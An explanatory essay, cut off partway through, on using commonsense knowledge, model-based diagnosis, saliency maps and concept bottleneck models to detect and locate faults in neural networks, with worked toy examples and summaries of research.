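# Commonsense structure in model-based explanations for debugging neural networks

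## What are model-based explanations, and what does common sense add to them?

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a caption, through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters, the numbers that control those operations, come from training on many examples, not from a programmer. Engineers now use neural networks in cars and hospitals, but the networks still make mistakes that no sensible person would make. In *Anomaly Detection Through Explanations*, a doctoral thesis at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Gilpin (2020) imagines a vision system that reports a mailbox walking across the street, or an elephant in the sky.

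A model-based explanation accounts for a prediction using an explicit structure that a person can read. The structure may be part of the network itself or a separate model of how the world, or the system, ought to behave. Engineers can build such a structure using commonsense knowledge, meaning the facts about everyday things that people take for granted, such as that mailboxes do not move by themselves. The hope is that someone who can compare a prediction with these facts has a chance of noticing that it is absurd, finding out what went wrong and fixing it.

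### Why a network is hard to debug

A printout of every parameter and operation in a neural network would, strictly speaking, fully explain its prediction, but it would be useless. In *Explaining Explanations*, a survey of explanation methods, Gilpin, Bau and colleagues (2018) estimate that ResNet, a popular image classifier at the time, has about 5 × 10⁷ learned parameters and performs about 10¹⁰ arithmetic operations for a single image. Training makes the network even harder to understand because it usually rewards only the final answer. In a set of slides also titled *Explaining Explanations*, Gilpin (2020) summarizes training as an instruction to the hidden layers, the stages between input and output, to do more of "whatever you did in the middle" after a correct answer and less after a wrong one. The hidden layers therefore don't have to compute anything that has a name in English. Such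 a network is called a black box, meaning a system whose outputs anyone can observe but whose internal workings are either inaccessible or, as here, open to inspection but not understood.

Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*, describe a recognition network as ŷ = g(f(x)), where f turns the image x into a list of features and g turns the features into a label ŷ. They report that most work concentrates on g and on the finished features. Studies of f itself are still at an early stage and look mainly at its top layers.

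Debugging has three stages: detecting that a model is faulty, locating the cause and repairing it. Detection requires a standard to compare the output with. During testing, the standard is the correct label, which a person has supplied. Once the network is deployed, there is usually no such label, because the network is being used to predict it.

Faults are harder to locate in a neural network than in ordinary software, because the cause of a mistake may lie in the training pictures rather than in a faulty line of code. If nearly every cow in those pictures stands on grass, training can produce a network that responds to grass and outputs "cow". This is a spurious correlation, a pattern that predicts the label in the training data but has no real connection with it. The repair might then be to collect other pictures and retrain the network, to correct one of its intermediate computations,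 or to leave it unchanged and filter its outputs. *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual practice as a loop in which people analyse a fitted model and, if the answers do not satisfy them, change the problem, the data or the model and repeat the analysis.

An explanation can help with one of these stages but not the others, and it also matters how early the help comes. Gilpin's thesis borrows a distinction from software engineering between an error, which is an incorrect internal state, and a failure, which is incorrect external behaviour that has consequences. If a program writes one place too far in memory, that is an error, and it leads to a failure if it overwrites a value that a safety-critical process needs. Similarly, a vision system that mislabels a mailbox at the roadside may not change how the car drives, but the same mislabelling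 in the car's path could make it brake. Checking the label could catch the error before the car brakes.

### Two meanings of "model-based"

Researchers in two largely unrelated traditions use the phrase "model-based explanations", and the ambiguity causes problems because the two kinds of model have different uses in debugging.

Murdoch and colleagues use "model" to mean the predictor, and model-based interpretability means restricting the predictor's form so that people can see directly what it has learned. Their simplest case is a sparse linear model, which multiplies each input variable by a weight and adds up the results, with nearly all the weights forced to zero. The explanation consists of the few variables with nonzero weights and the sign and size of those weights. If a small change in the data changes which variables these are, Murdoch and colleagues advise against interpreting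 the weights at all. The alternative is a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after training without changing the network. The best-known kind is feature attribution, which scores how much each pixel or word contributed to a prediction.

Murdoch and colleagues compare interpretable predictors with post-hoc methods using two kinds of accuracy. Predictive accuracy is how well the model fits the data, and descriptive accuracy is how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned. Restricting the predictor's form gives high descriptive accuracy but leaves fewer models to choose from, so predictive accuracy may fall. A post-hoc method does not affect predictive accuracy but may describe a complicated network badly. Concept bottleneck models are an attempt to build a readable predictor for photographs, where a sparse list of pixels would be uninformative. These networks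 first predict named concepts, then compute the answer from those concepts alone.

The other tradition comes from the repair of machines, and its model is a description of how a device should behave. Hamscher and Davis (1987), in *Issues in Model Based Troubleshooting*, start from the observation that anyone who wants to know why a thing has stopped working does well to know how it was meant to work. de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, show what follows from this with a small circuit. It has three multipliers and two adders:

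- M1 multiplies A by C, M2 multiplies B by D, and M3 multiplies C by E.
- A1 adds the results of M1 and M2 to give the output F.
- A2 adds the results of M2 and M3 to give the output G.

With inputs A = 3, B = 2, C = 2, D = 3 and E = 3, each multiplier should yield 6 and both outputs should be 12. A technician measures G = 12, as expected, but F = 10.

The discrepancy at F is a symptom. The prediction F = 12 relied on A1, M1 and M2, so at least one of them is faulty. De Kleer and Williams call such a set a conflict. The value of G looks normal but yields a second conflict. If A1 and M1 both work, M2 must have output 4, since 6 + 4 = 10. If M3 and A2 also work, G should then be 10. It is 12, so at least one of A1, A2, M1 and M3 is faulty. A diagnosis has to account for both conflicts, and there are four minimal ones: A1 alone, M1 alone, A2 together with M2, or M2 together with M3. Before any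 measurement, there were 2⁵ = 32 combinations of working and broken parts. The best next step is to measure the output of M1, because that reading separates the two single-fault candidates.

Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, put the idea into logic. Let SD be the system description, OBS the observations, and AB(c) the statement that component c is abnormal. Something is wrong when

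SD ∪ OBS ∪ {¬AB(c₁), …, ¬AB(cₙ)}

is inconsistent, that is, when what people observe cannot be true if every component is working normally. A diagnosis is a smallest set of components such that consistency returns once the reasoner stops assuming that they are normal. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal sets that share at least one member with every conflict, which is how the four candidates above arise.

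Neither procedure needs a list of the ways adders break, because each can start from a description of correct behaviour. This makes the approach attractive for networks, whose mistakes nobody can list in advance. However, Davis (1982), in *Diagnosis Based on Description of Structure and Function*, argued that debugging by violated expectations cannot deal with some well-known classes of fault, because it makes a hidden assumption about which kinds of fault exist. Producing the description can also be difficult. Davis (1988), in *Model-Based Reasoning*, judged that researchers knew how to reason from a model to a diagnosis but not how to model the behaviour of complex devices.

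Fault detection carries over easily from circuits to neural networks, because an engineer can write down some expectations about the output and look for conflicts. Locating the fault does not carry over easily, because Reiter's definition assumes components with known jobs. M2 is supposed to multiply, but nobody can write down what parameter number 31,407,112 is supposed to do. The two traditions can be combined in a network that predicts through readable intermediate representations, such as "has wheels" or "has a beak". A person can have expectations about these parts, so they can be found at fault.

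### What an explanation describes, and whether to believe it

In their survey, Gilpin and colleagues judge explanations on two scales, interpretability and completeness. Interpretability is how well people can understand the description, which depends on what they already know. Completeness is how accurate the description is, and a more complete description lets people predict the system's behaviour in more situations. For example, a printout of every parameter is perfectly complete but hardly interpretable, while "It looked at the wheels" is easy to understand but predicts little. Because of this trade-off, Gilpin and colleagues want methods that let users move from a simple account to a fuller one. They consider it unethical to win trust with a simplified description when users cannot understand its limits.

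These definitions are not universal. According to Wan and colleagues, most of the literature uses "explainability" and "interpretability" interchangeably.

Gilpin and colleagues also sort methods by what they explain:

- Explanations of processing answer why this input led to that output. One way is to fit a simple stand-in model to the network's behaviour near one input; another is to highlight the pixels that mattered most.
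- Explanations of representations answer what information the network contains. A researcher may test, for instance, whether a single unit inside it responds to windows or to fur.
- Explanation-producing systems have an architecture, or a training procedure, that makes their own behaviour easier to explain. Some write out a sentence beginning with "because".

They compare explaining a network's processing to following an ordinary program's execution trace, and explaining its representations to describing the program's data structures.

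Any of these explanations can be convincing but untrue. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the prediction. They imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model's prediction is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust predictions with sensible-looking highlights, and their decisions would improve, even though none of the highlights showed how the model reached its prediction. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that neither users' performance nor their opinion of an explanation can establish its faithfulness, because people who could judge that would already understand the model. In their worst case, a judge reads a prediction of reoffending with a plausible but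 unfaithful explanation and mistakes the explanation for the model's real reasoning.

Plausibility can make an explanation harmful for debugging. If a network detects grass and outputs "cow", a faithful explanation would point at the grass, which would look odd and so reveal the fault. A plausible explanation would hide the fault by pointing at the cow.

Even a readable model may not explain its predictions faithfully. Jacovi and Goldberg credit Cynthia Rudin with the argument that interpretable models explain themselves more faithfully than post-hoc methods explain black boxes, but reply that "inherently interpretable" is a claim that someone has to verify. Attention, a mechanism that weights the parts of an input, was considered inherently interpretable until several studies cast doubt on it. Because an explanation simplifies, it must go wrong for some inputs, so Jacovi and Goldberg would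 rather have researchers measure how faithful a method is, for which models and on which inputs, than demand perfection.

Some explanations make no claim about the network's reasoning. In Gilpin's thesis, a justification describes whether something is right or reasonable, whereas an explanation also gives causes, context or consequences. "Reject this label, because mailboxes do not walk" is a justification. It can be an excellent reason to reject the label, but it doesn't describe how the network arrived at that label, so it would be a mistake to fault it as unfaithful. However, Gilpin and colleagues describe systems that generate fluent "because" sentences from the network's decision after it has been made, and a reader could easily mistake such a sentence for an account of the mechanism.

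### Common sense as data

A program can use commonsense knowledge only if someone has written it down. The best-known public collection is ConceptNet, which Speer, Chin and Havasi (2016), in *ConceptNet 5.5*, describe as a graph that connects words and phrases by labelled edges. Its contents come from many sources, among them experts, volunteers and games whose players supply facts as they play. *Knowledge graphs for empirical concept retrieval* (2024) puts its size at over 200,000 concepts and over 30 kinds of relation. Each edge amounts to a triple of two concepts and a relation. Some illustrations in that format:

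- (mailbox, LocatedNear, street)
- (dog, IsA, animal)
- (lamp-post, MadeOf, metal)
- (leash, UsedFor, walking a dog)

These triples are banal, as commonsense facts should be. The first holds normally rather than always, since a mailbox in a warehouse is still a mailbox. Reiter's logic can express such statements. One of his own examples is that an adult's heart normally beats between 70 and 90 times a minute, and he took the "abnormal" predicate from John McCarthy, who had used it to formalise commonsense reasoning. The four triples alone do not rule out a walking lamp-post. A program also needs a rule, for example that whatever goes for a walk must be able to move, and some way of working out that a metal post cannot. A reasonableness monitor provides both. It is a separate program that judges a network's output against commonsense knowledge and rules and gives reasons for its verdict.

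An unreasonable prediction conflicts with commonsense knowledge, but it isn't necessarily false. Suppose a network captions two photographs, one of a man walking a dog and another of a cow that really is standing in a living room. Even if both captions are accurate, the second is unreasonable.

| Photograph | Caption | True? | Reasonable? | Result of a commonsense check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Man walking a dog | "a woman walking a dog" | No | Yes | Misses the mistake |
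| Man walking a dog | "a dog walking a lamp-post" | No | No | Catches the mistake |
| Cow in a living room | "a cow in a living room" | Yes | No | Raises a false alarm |

The common-sense check compares the caption with general knowledge rather than with the photograph, so it can run without a correct label, which most deployed networks don't have. But it cannot catch a plausible error, such as "a woman walking a dog" when the photograph shows a man. It also misses bad reasoning behind a true caption. If a network outputs "dog" wherever there is a leash, it can correctly produce "a man walking a dog", and the fault stays hidden until a photograph shows a leash on a hook. To find the fault earlier, someone would have to apply common sense to the network's reasons as well as its answer, and that requires a faithful explanation of those reasons.

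The cow raises a difficulty that de Kleer and Williams had already described for machines. A conflict between a model and a device doesn't show which is at fault. A repairer presumes that the model is right and the device is broken, while a scientist forming a theory presumes that the device is right and revises the model. A commonsense check always uses the repairer's assumption, so it treats the network as wrong whenever its output conflicts with common sense. That is reasonable when the caption has a dog walking a lamp-post, but not when somebody has let a cow into the house. How often the assumption is right depends on how rare true oddities are among the inputs, compared with absurd mistakes by the network. The value of the check also depends on how much harm a false alarm does. A person sorting holiday photographs can ignore one, but in a car, an alarm that discards an unlikely but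 real obstacle could be worse than no check at all.

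## What can post-hoc explanations tell someone debugging a black box?

Engineers often have to debug networks that nobody built to be readable, so they turn to post-hoc explanations. Suppose an engineer receives a network that labels photographs of cows correctly, and wants to know whether it responds to the cow or to the grass. The usual tool is feature attribution, which scores each pixel and displays the scores as a heat map, or saliency map. A map with bright grass would show that the network relies on a spurious correlation between grass and cows. But the engineer may not get such a map, or may not recognise what it means.

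### Scoring two features by hand

A toy network with two inputs is enough to show how the main methods work. Let s measure how strongly a photograph shows the shape of a cow, let g measure how green its background is, and suppose that the network's score for "cow" is

f(s, g) = 2g + s·g.

The engineer does not know this formula. A cow in a field has s = 1 and g = 1, which gives a score of 3.

The simplest attribution is the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when each part of the input changes slightly. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) defines it as E(x) = ∂S/∂x, where S is the model's output and x the input. Here ∂f/∂s = g = 1 and ∂f/∂g = 2 + s = 3, so the output is three times as sensitive to the background as to the cow. Computing the gradient requires access to the network's parameters.

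LIME, short for local interpretable model-agnostic explanations, needs only the outputs. It varies the input many times, records what the network returns, and fits a simple model to the results, giving nearby inputs more weight. Four variations will do for the toy network:

| s | g | f(s, g) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.61 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.19 |
| 1.1 | 0.9 | 2.79 |
| 1.1 | 1.1 | 3.41 |

All four variations are equally far from the original photograph, so they get equal weight. Raising s from 0.9 to 1.1 increases the average output from 2.90 to 3.10, a slope of 1. Raising g by the same amount increases it from 2.70 to 3.30, a slope of 3. The fitted stand-in, or local surrogate, is s + 3g − 1, and its slopes match the gradient because the variations were small.

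Integrated gradients, a third method, compares the input with a baseline that represents the absence of every feature, such as a black image. It averages each feature's gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input, then multiplies that average by the feature's change from the baseline. With a baseline of s = g = 0, the gradients at a fraction α of the way are α for the cow and 2 + α for the grass, so the attributions are 0.5 and 2.5. They add up to 3, the difference between the photograph's score and the baseline's. SHAP, which averages the effect of adding a feature over every possible order of adding features, gives the same attributions here.

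All the methods would show that the grass matters, but they disagree about how much because they measure different things. The gradient describes the effect of tiny changes to this photograph, while integrated gradients and SHAP divide up the difference between the model's output for the photograph and its output for a baseline that may look nothing like it. Even LIME would give 0.5 and 2.5 if the engineer switched each feature fully on and off, with equal weights, instead of nudging it. A real heat map covers thousands of pixels with no labels such as "grass", so somebody still has to look at the bright patches and decide whether they are a problem.

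### Does the map depend on the network at all?

A heat map can look sensible even if it has little to do with the network. In the 2018 paper, Adebayo and colleagues found that several maps look strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model or training data.

They therefore proposed two sanity checks. In the first, they replaced a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the second, they trained a network on shuffled labels. Such a network can memorise its training images with over 95 per cent accuracy, but does no better than chance on new ones. An explanation that concerns the relation between images and labels should change when that relation disappears.

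The gradient changed in both tests, as did GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative values while tracing the gradient back, did not change however many layers were randomised. With integrated gradients, the signed scores lost all correlation with the original ranking almost at once, but the outline of a bird was still visible in the map after several blocks of the network had been randomised. The outline came from the input image, which the method multiplies by the gradient. A person looking at the map could easily have mistaken it for an explanation of the trained network.

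A saliency map that stays the same when the network's weights are randomized cannot help debug that network. It is less certain which methods fail this test, because *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the data. Guided backpropagation also passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Even a method that passes can produce maps that depend on the weights but misrepresent what they do.

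### Bugs in the data, the model and the input

A more direct test is to plant a fault and see whether the explanation reveals it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) sort faults into three classes by where they enter. Data contamination is a defect in the training examples or their labels. Model contamination is a defect in the parameters, such as when a coding error resets some of them. Test-time contamination is a defect in the input at prediction time, such as a kind of image absent from the training data.

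They planted four bugs and applied a range of attribution methods. They also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company selling animal classifiers. These testers saw photographs of dogs, the network's predictions and heat maps from the gradient, SmoothGrad (which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image) or integrated gradients. Participants then rated how likely they were to recommend the network for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely").

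| Class | Planted bug | What the maps showed | Users' verdict (medians for gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Not applicable | 4, 4, 3 |
| Data | Background gives away the label | The background stood out | 2, 2, 3 |
| Data | Wrong training labels | Almost the same map as with the right label | 1, 2, 1 |
| Model | Reset weights | Some methods gave an unchanged map | Rejected |
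| Test-time | Unfamiliar kind of image | Similar-looking map, different pixel ranking | Not recommended |

For the background bug, they pasted every bird onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The network then scored 97 per cent on backgrounds with no animal in them, so it had learned the shortcut. They compared each map with an ideal one using the structural similarity index, which measures how alike two images look, with 1 meaning identical. Against an ideal map adjusted for how the method scored the background alone, all 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98. That adjustment makes the test easier because it compares each method partly with its own output. Against a plain mask of the background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

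Wrong labels were harder to spot. After flipping a tenth of the training labels, the researchers compared the map for a mislabelled image with the map from a network that had learned the correct label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so the maps would have given little help to somebody looking for labelling errors. Guided backpropagation and several related methods failed to detect reset weights, as they had in 2018. The maps for unfamiliar images could mislead a viewer. The gradient map of a piece of clothing looked much the same (0.70) whether the network had trained on clothing or on handwritten digits, although the two rankings of the pixels were practically uncorrelated.

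Participants rejected most of the faulty networks, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. They rarely cited the heat maps. The researchers acknowledge that this may partly reflect the task, since people who know dogs can check a breed for themselves but might rely more on the maps in an unfamiliar task.

The background bug is the most informative case, because the predictions gave people less reason to object. Most participants said the map had not highlighted the part they expected, and two of the three median ratings were 2, down from 4 for the sound network. So the maps seem to have made people suspicious. But the ratings varied widely, and some participants still recommended the network.

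### Faults that nobody suspects

In success stories about post-hoc explanations, the engineers often know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, mention a well-known example in which Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME to show that a network recognised wolves by the snow behind them. The paper contrasts this with the case of an engineer who inherits a network for detecting knee arthritis and does not know that it relies on a hospital's tag in the corner of the X-ray.

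To simulate this, they added three signals to X-rays of hands and knees and to photographs of dogs: a text tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared in only one class. They then added the signal to images that the network had assigned to another class and counted how often the prediction switched. They called a network "spurious" if its predictions switched more than 85 per cent of the time and "normal" if they switched less than 10 per cent.

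Attribution worked fairly well when the tag was present and the user knew about it. On the hand X-rays, the four methods produced maps with a similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map of the tag. But they also highlighted the tag when the network didn't use it. Maps from normal networks had a similarity of 0.46 to 0.61 to the same ideal map, so a bright tag was weak evidence of a fault. None of the methods handled the blur reliably.

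An engineer who does not suspect the tag may inspect only X-rays without one, and a heat map cannot highlight something that is not in the picture. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely the maps from spurious and normal networks resembled each other on such images, reasoning that a close resemblance would give the engineer no cause for concern. They conclude that the methods do not reveal an unknown tag, but their results support this less clearly than the conclusion suggests. Guided backpropagation had a similarity of 0.75, but the other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which is only a weak resemblance by the paper's own rule of thumb. Even when the maps differ, though, an engineer with a single network has no normal one to compare it with, and would not know that a hospital tag caused the difference.

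This may explain why *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) reaches the more hopeful conclusion in its subtitle, that some post-hoc explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations. It also compares explanations from spurious and non-spurious models. A measurable difference between two networks shows that the explanations contain some information about the fault, but a user with only one network still has to extract it.

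The 2022 study also tested methods other than heat maps. TCAV tests how sensitive a prediction is to a concept that the user supplies as a set of example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when someone tested for them, with fewer false alarms than attribution, but the scores for other concepts did not indicate the problem. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction, and they too required the user to pick an input that contained the signal.

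Another 200 people then rated networks on the five-point scale. About half had trained a machine learning model before. Some received a warning about possible spurious signals and others did not. The median ratings were:

| Explanation | Sound network, no warning | Faulty network, no warning | Sound network, warning | Faulty network, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
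| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the participants who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the faulty network. Without a warning, SmoothGrad and TCAV still lowered its median rating from 4 to 3. That helps, but it would not be enough in a hospital, because a reviewer who feels neutral about a defective network may well approve it. Participants who saw influence functions gave the sound network an equally middling rating, so their lower rating for the faulty one is weak evidence that the explanations helped them spot the fault.

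### Why an attribution score can mislead

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that the problem behind these failures is fundamental to a large family of attribution methods. Methods in this family, which includes integrated gradients and SHAP, are complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on the baseline, as 0.5 and 2.5 added up to 3 above. It is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the score it would get on its own.

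A case with one feature shows how such scores go wrong. Let b be the brightness of a watermark, let the image in question have b = 0.5, and let the baseline be b = 0. With only one feature, completeness forces the attribution to equal f(0.5) − f(0). Compare three networks:

- Network A outputs 0 at every brightness. The attribution is 0, and the watermark indeed has no effect.
- Network B's output climbs from 0 to 1 at b = 0.25, then falls in a straight line through 0 at b = 0.5. The attribution is again 0, but a slight change in the watermark changes the output sharply.
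- Network C's output climbs from 0 to 1 at b = 0.25 and stays there. The attribution is 1, although slight changes around b = 0.5 do nothing.

So a network may still use a feature that has zero attribution, and its output near the image in question may be insensitive to a feature that has a large one.

The theorem generalises this. It concerns a user who wants to decide between two hypotheses about how the output behaves when one feature varies within a distance δ of an example, using only the attribution. It needs two assumptions. The feature must have room to vary continuously around the example, with part of the baseline falling outside the range of interest. The class of possible models must also be rich enough to contain functions that behave in the hypothesised way inside that range and consist of two linear pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size satisfy this. Then for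 every complete and linear method, and for every rule the user might apply to its scores,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

Specificity is the chance of correctly keeping the first hypothesis, and sensitivity is the chance of correctly rejecting it. Both are worst-case values over the models that fit. Tossing a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already achieves equality.

The theorem is a worst-case result. It doesn't show that SHAP is wrong about any particular network, and trained networks might be better behaved than the counterexamples. Bilodeau and colleagues address this possibility with a further proof and a set of experiments. For a very simple family of one-variable polynomials, they prove that the sign of the attribution disagrees with the true local direction between a quarter and half of the time on average. They also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, and SHAP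 and integrated gradients came out close to random guessing in nearly all of the experiments. The gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing. The image result is less damning than it sounds, because the experiments tested individual pixels, while someone looking for a hospital tag cares about a whole region.

The theorem still allows several approaches. If the model is linear, the attributions recover its behaviour exactly. The gradient is reliable for sufficiently small changes. The user can also skip attribution and query the network directly. If the output cannot change faster than a known rate L, then n random queries detect an effect of size ε with no false alarms and a sensitivity of 1 − (1 − 2ε/Lδ)ⁿ, where δ is the size of the change in the feature. With L = 1, δ = 5 per cent and ε = 1 per cent, five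 queries give a sensitivity of about 92 per cent. But the number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features, and Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that ten pixels would take roughly 20,000. The engineer also has to choose which ten pixels to test, which is difficult when the fault is unsuspected.

Correlated features cause a separate problem. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when the features are collinear, meaning that they vary together. Spurious correlations tend to make features collinear. If cows and grass nearly always appear together in the training data, one training run may produce a network that relies on the cow, and another may produce an equally accurate network that relies on the grass. An engineer can then learn little about one network from an attribution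 for the other, and so has to repeat the check after every retraining.

### How comparing thousands of maps exposed real faults

Post-hoc methods have nevertheless found faults that nobody planted. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2020) is named after a horse in Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading its examiner's body language. Anders, Weber and colleagues looked for similar shortcuts in a network trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes.

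Nobody could inspect a heat map for every photograph, so an extended version of spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) narrows the search. For each class, it computes an attribution map for every image, groups the maps by similarity, and scores how cleanly the groups separate. If the network recognises most garbage trucks by their shape but some by another cue, the maps for the exceptions should form their own group. A person then looks at the distinct groups in the highest-scoring classes.

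This turned up a watermark that the network used to identify garbage trucks. In the "carton" class it turned up two watermarks, one in Chinese characters across the middle of the image and another in Latin letters in the corner. The network also identified stoles partly by the heads of the mannequins wearing them, and swimming trunks by bare male torsos.

Anders and colleagues manually checked the 20 classes with the highest scores, the 20 with the lowest and 63 chosen at random. Among the top 20, a higher score was a strong sign of a shortcut. In the other two sets the score was hardly better than chance, and some low-scoring classes contained shortcuts too. They also tested SpRAy on handwritten digits by training ten networks, each with a fifth of the examples of a different digit coloured. SpRAy flagged most of the networks that had learned the colour, but it missed the one trained with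 coloured 8s, which misclassified many coloured digits as 8s.

This differs in three ways from the studies in which attribution failed. The engineers had the training data, so they could inspect the images with the watermark. They compared maps with one another, which can expose a recurring oddity even when nobody anticipated it. The shortcuts were also visible objects in definite places, unlike the blur that the methods failed to reveal in the 2022 study.

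Above all, a person made the final judgement. In the "swimming trunks" class, the two most distinct groups contained good pictures of swimming trunks, and the torsos came third. The score does not distinguish a torso from a pair of trunks as a reason for the label. Someone has to know that a man can be bare-chested without wearing trunks, or that a stole does not need a head above it. The researchers supplied this commonsense knowledge themselves, relying on the class descriptions and what they call their subjective understanding of the images.

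Anders and colleagues also treated each finding as a hypothesis to test. After isolating a watermark, they could add it to clean images and measure how much the output changed. This test does not depend on the heat map being right. To repair the network, they either added the artefact to images from other classes and continued training, so that it no longer predicted the label, or inserted a step that suppressed the corresponding internal signal. They report that these repairs significantly reduced the network's reliance on the shortcuts.

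### Explain the black box, or replace it?

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should use an interpretable model whenever they feasibly can. A post-hoc explanation is a second account of the decision, which may differ from what the network computed. An interpretable model doesn't need a second account, because its decision rule is explicit and small enough for a person to follow. In the toy network, for example, anyone who could read the formula 2g + s·g would see, without LIME or a theorem about it, that an empty green field scores 2 out of 3 for "cow".

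An interpretable model may be less accurate, and somebody still has to verify that it is as interpretable as it looks. The most practical objection is that large language models and many other modern systems have no known interpretable form. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) make this point in *Position*, adding that post-hoc methods are therefore often the only tools available, though they agree that interpretable models are preferable where feasible. Rudin is a co-author, so the two camps are closer on this point than her 2019 argument might suggest. Her argument still seems strong for a model that predicts loan defaults from a dozen variables, but it offers no immediate alternative to a language model.

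The dispute has therefore shifted towards what a post-hoc explanation must do to deserve belief. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an explanation is useful for debugging only if it is falsifiable, meaning that some experiment could prove it wrong. A heat map alone isn't falsifiable, because it implies no definite prediction. The claim "the network uses the grass" can be tested by replacing the grass with a carpet. If the claim is true, the score for "cow" should fall, as it would in the toy network, where f(1, 0) = 0.

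Newer methods also have trouble meeting this demand. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a language model's internal activity as a small number of active "features", which researchers try to match with concepts. An engineer could find and fix a faulty feature if each had its own job, like the multipliers and adders in de Kleer and Williams's circuit, but Lee and colleagues describe several ways in which features often don't behave like this. Changing one feature may affect several behaviours, the same change may work on one input and fail on a similar one, and several features may appear to control the same behaviour. In one case, a feature that researchers had identified from chat data and associated with refusing requests did not carry over to ordinary web text. Some repairs have succeeded when tested. For example, a programming tool called Sieve improved a model's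 performance on tasks involving regular expressions by strengthening the relevant features, although this was a fairly narrow repair.

Most published work does not yet meet the standard. Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model classify 617 papers on explainability from three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024. It found that 77 per cent proposed a new method, while only 11 per cent formally defined what an explanation should achieve and 11 per cent included a user study. These figures are approximate because the model's answers matched the researchers' on 88 per cent of the 25 they checked.

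They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners, about half of whom had used explanations for debugging. Feature attribution was the most popular approach, and over three quarters of respondents said explanations had helped them significantly or moderately. Yet 44 per cent said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality, and almost a quarter had either not evaluated its faithfulness or assumed it. People who found the tools useful may also have been more willing to answer. The survey is decent evidence that practitioners want explanations and find uses for them, but satisfied users who have not checked an explanation cannot tell whether it described the network correctly.

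## Does predicting through named concepts make a network's decisions more explainable?

An engineer who can still design the network can avoid some of this guesswork by making it predict named concepts first and then compute its output from them. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived an older idea of this kind with a simple method. It resized one layer of an ordinary network to have one unit per concept and trained each unit to predict its concept. The layer is called a bottleneck because everything after it uses only the concept scores.

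### A kitchen with a bed in it

The network has two stages. The first, g, turns an input x into concept scores ĉ = g(x), and the second, f, turns those scores into an answer ŷ = f(ĉ). (Wan and colleagues swap the two letters.) Each training example needs an input x, the correct answer y and the true concept values c, which people usually have to supply.

Suppose a scene classifier scores three concepts, stove, sink and bed, from 0 for absent to 1 for present. Its second stage has learned two formulas and gives whichever answer gets the higher total:

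- kitchen = 3·stove + 2·sink − bed
- bedroom = 2·bed

For one photograph, the first stage outputs 0.9 for stove, 0.3 for sink and 0.8 for bed. The total for "kitchen" is 2.7 + 0.6 − 0.8 = 2.5 and the total for "bedroom" is 1.6, so the network predicts "kitchen".

An ordinary classifier would have output only "kitchen". This network also gives "bed" a score of 0.8, and since kitchens don't usually contain beds, someone should check the photograph. Suppose it shows a bedroom with a black television, which the first stage has scored as a stove. The engineer sets the stove score to 0 and recomputes. "Kitchen" drops to −0.2 and "bedroom" stays at 1.6, so the answer changes to "bedroom". Koh and colleagues call such a correction an intervention. It also shows, in everyday terms, that the network would have answered "bedroom" if it had not detected a stove.

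Like the reading at M1 in de Kleer and Williams's circuit, the concept scores let the engineer work out which stage is at fault. If the photograph had shown a studio flat with a real stove and a real bed, the scores would have been right, and any mistake would have been in the second stage, perhaps in its small penalty for beds. Changing that penalty would affect every photograph, whereas an intervention corrects only one answer.

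### Training the two stages

Koh and colleagues compare three ways to train such a network. Let L_C measure the error in the concepts and L_Y the error in the answer, with each sum running over the training examples:

- Independent training chooses g to minimise Σ L_C(g(x), c) and, separately, f to minimise Σ L_Y(f(c), y).
- Sequential training chooses g in the same way, then trains f on the predicted scores, minimising Σ L_Y(f(g(x)), y).
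- Joint training chooses both at once to minimise Σ [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c)].

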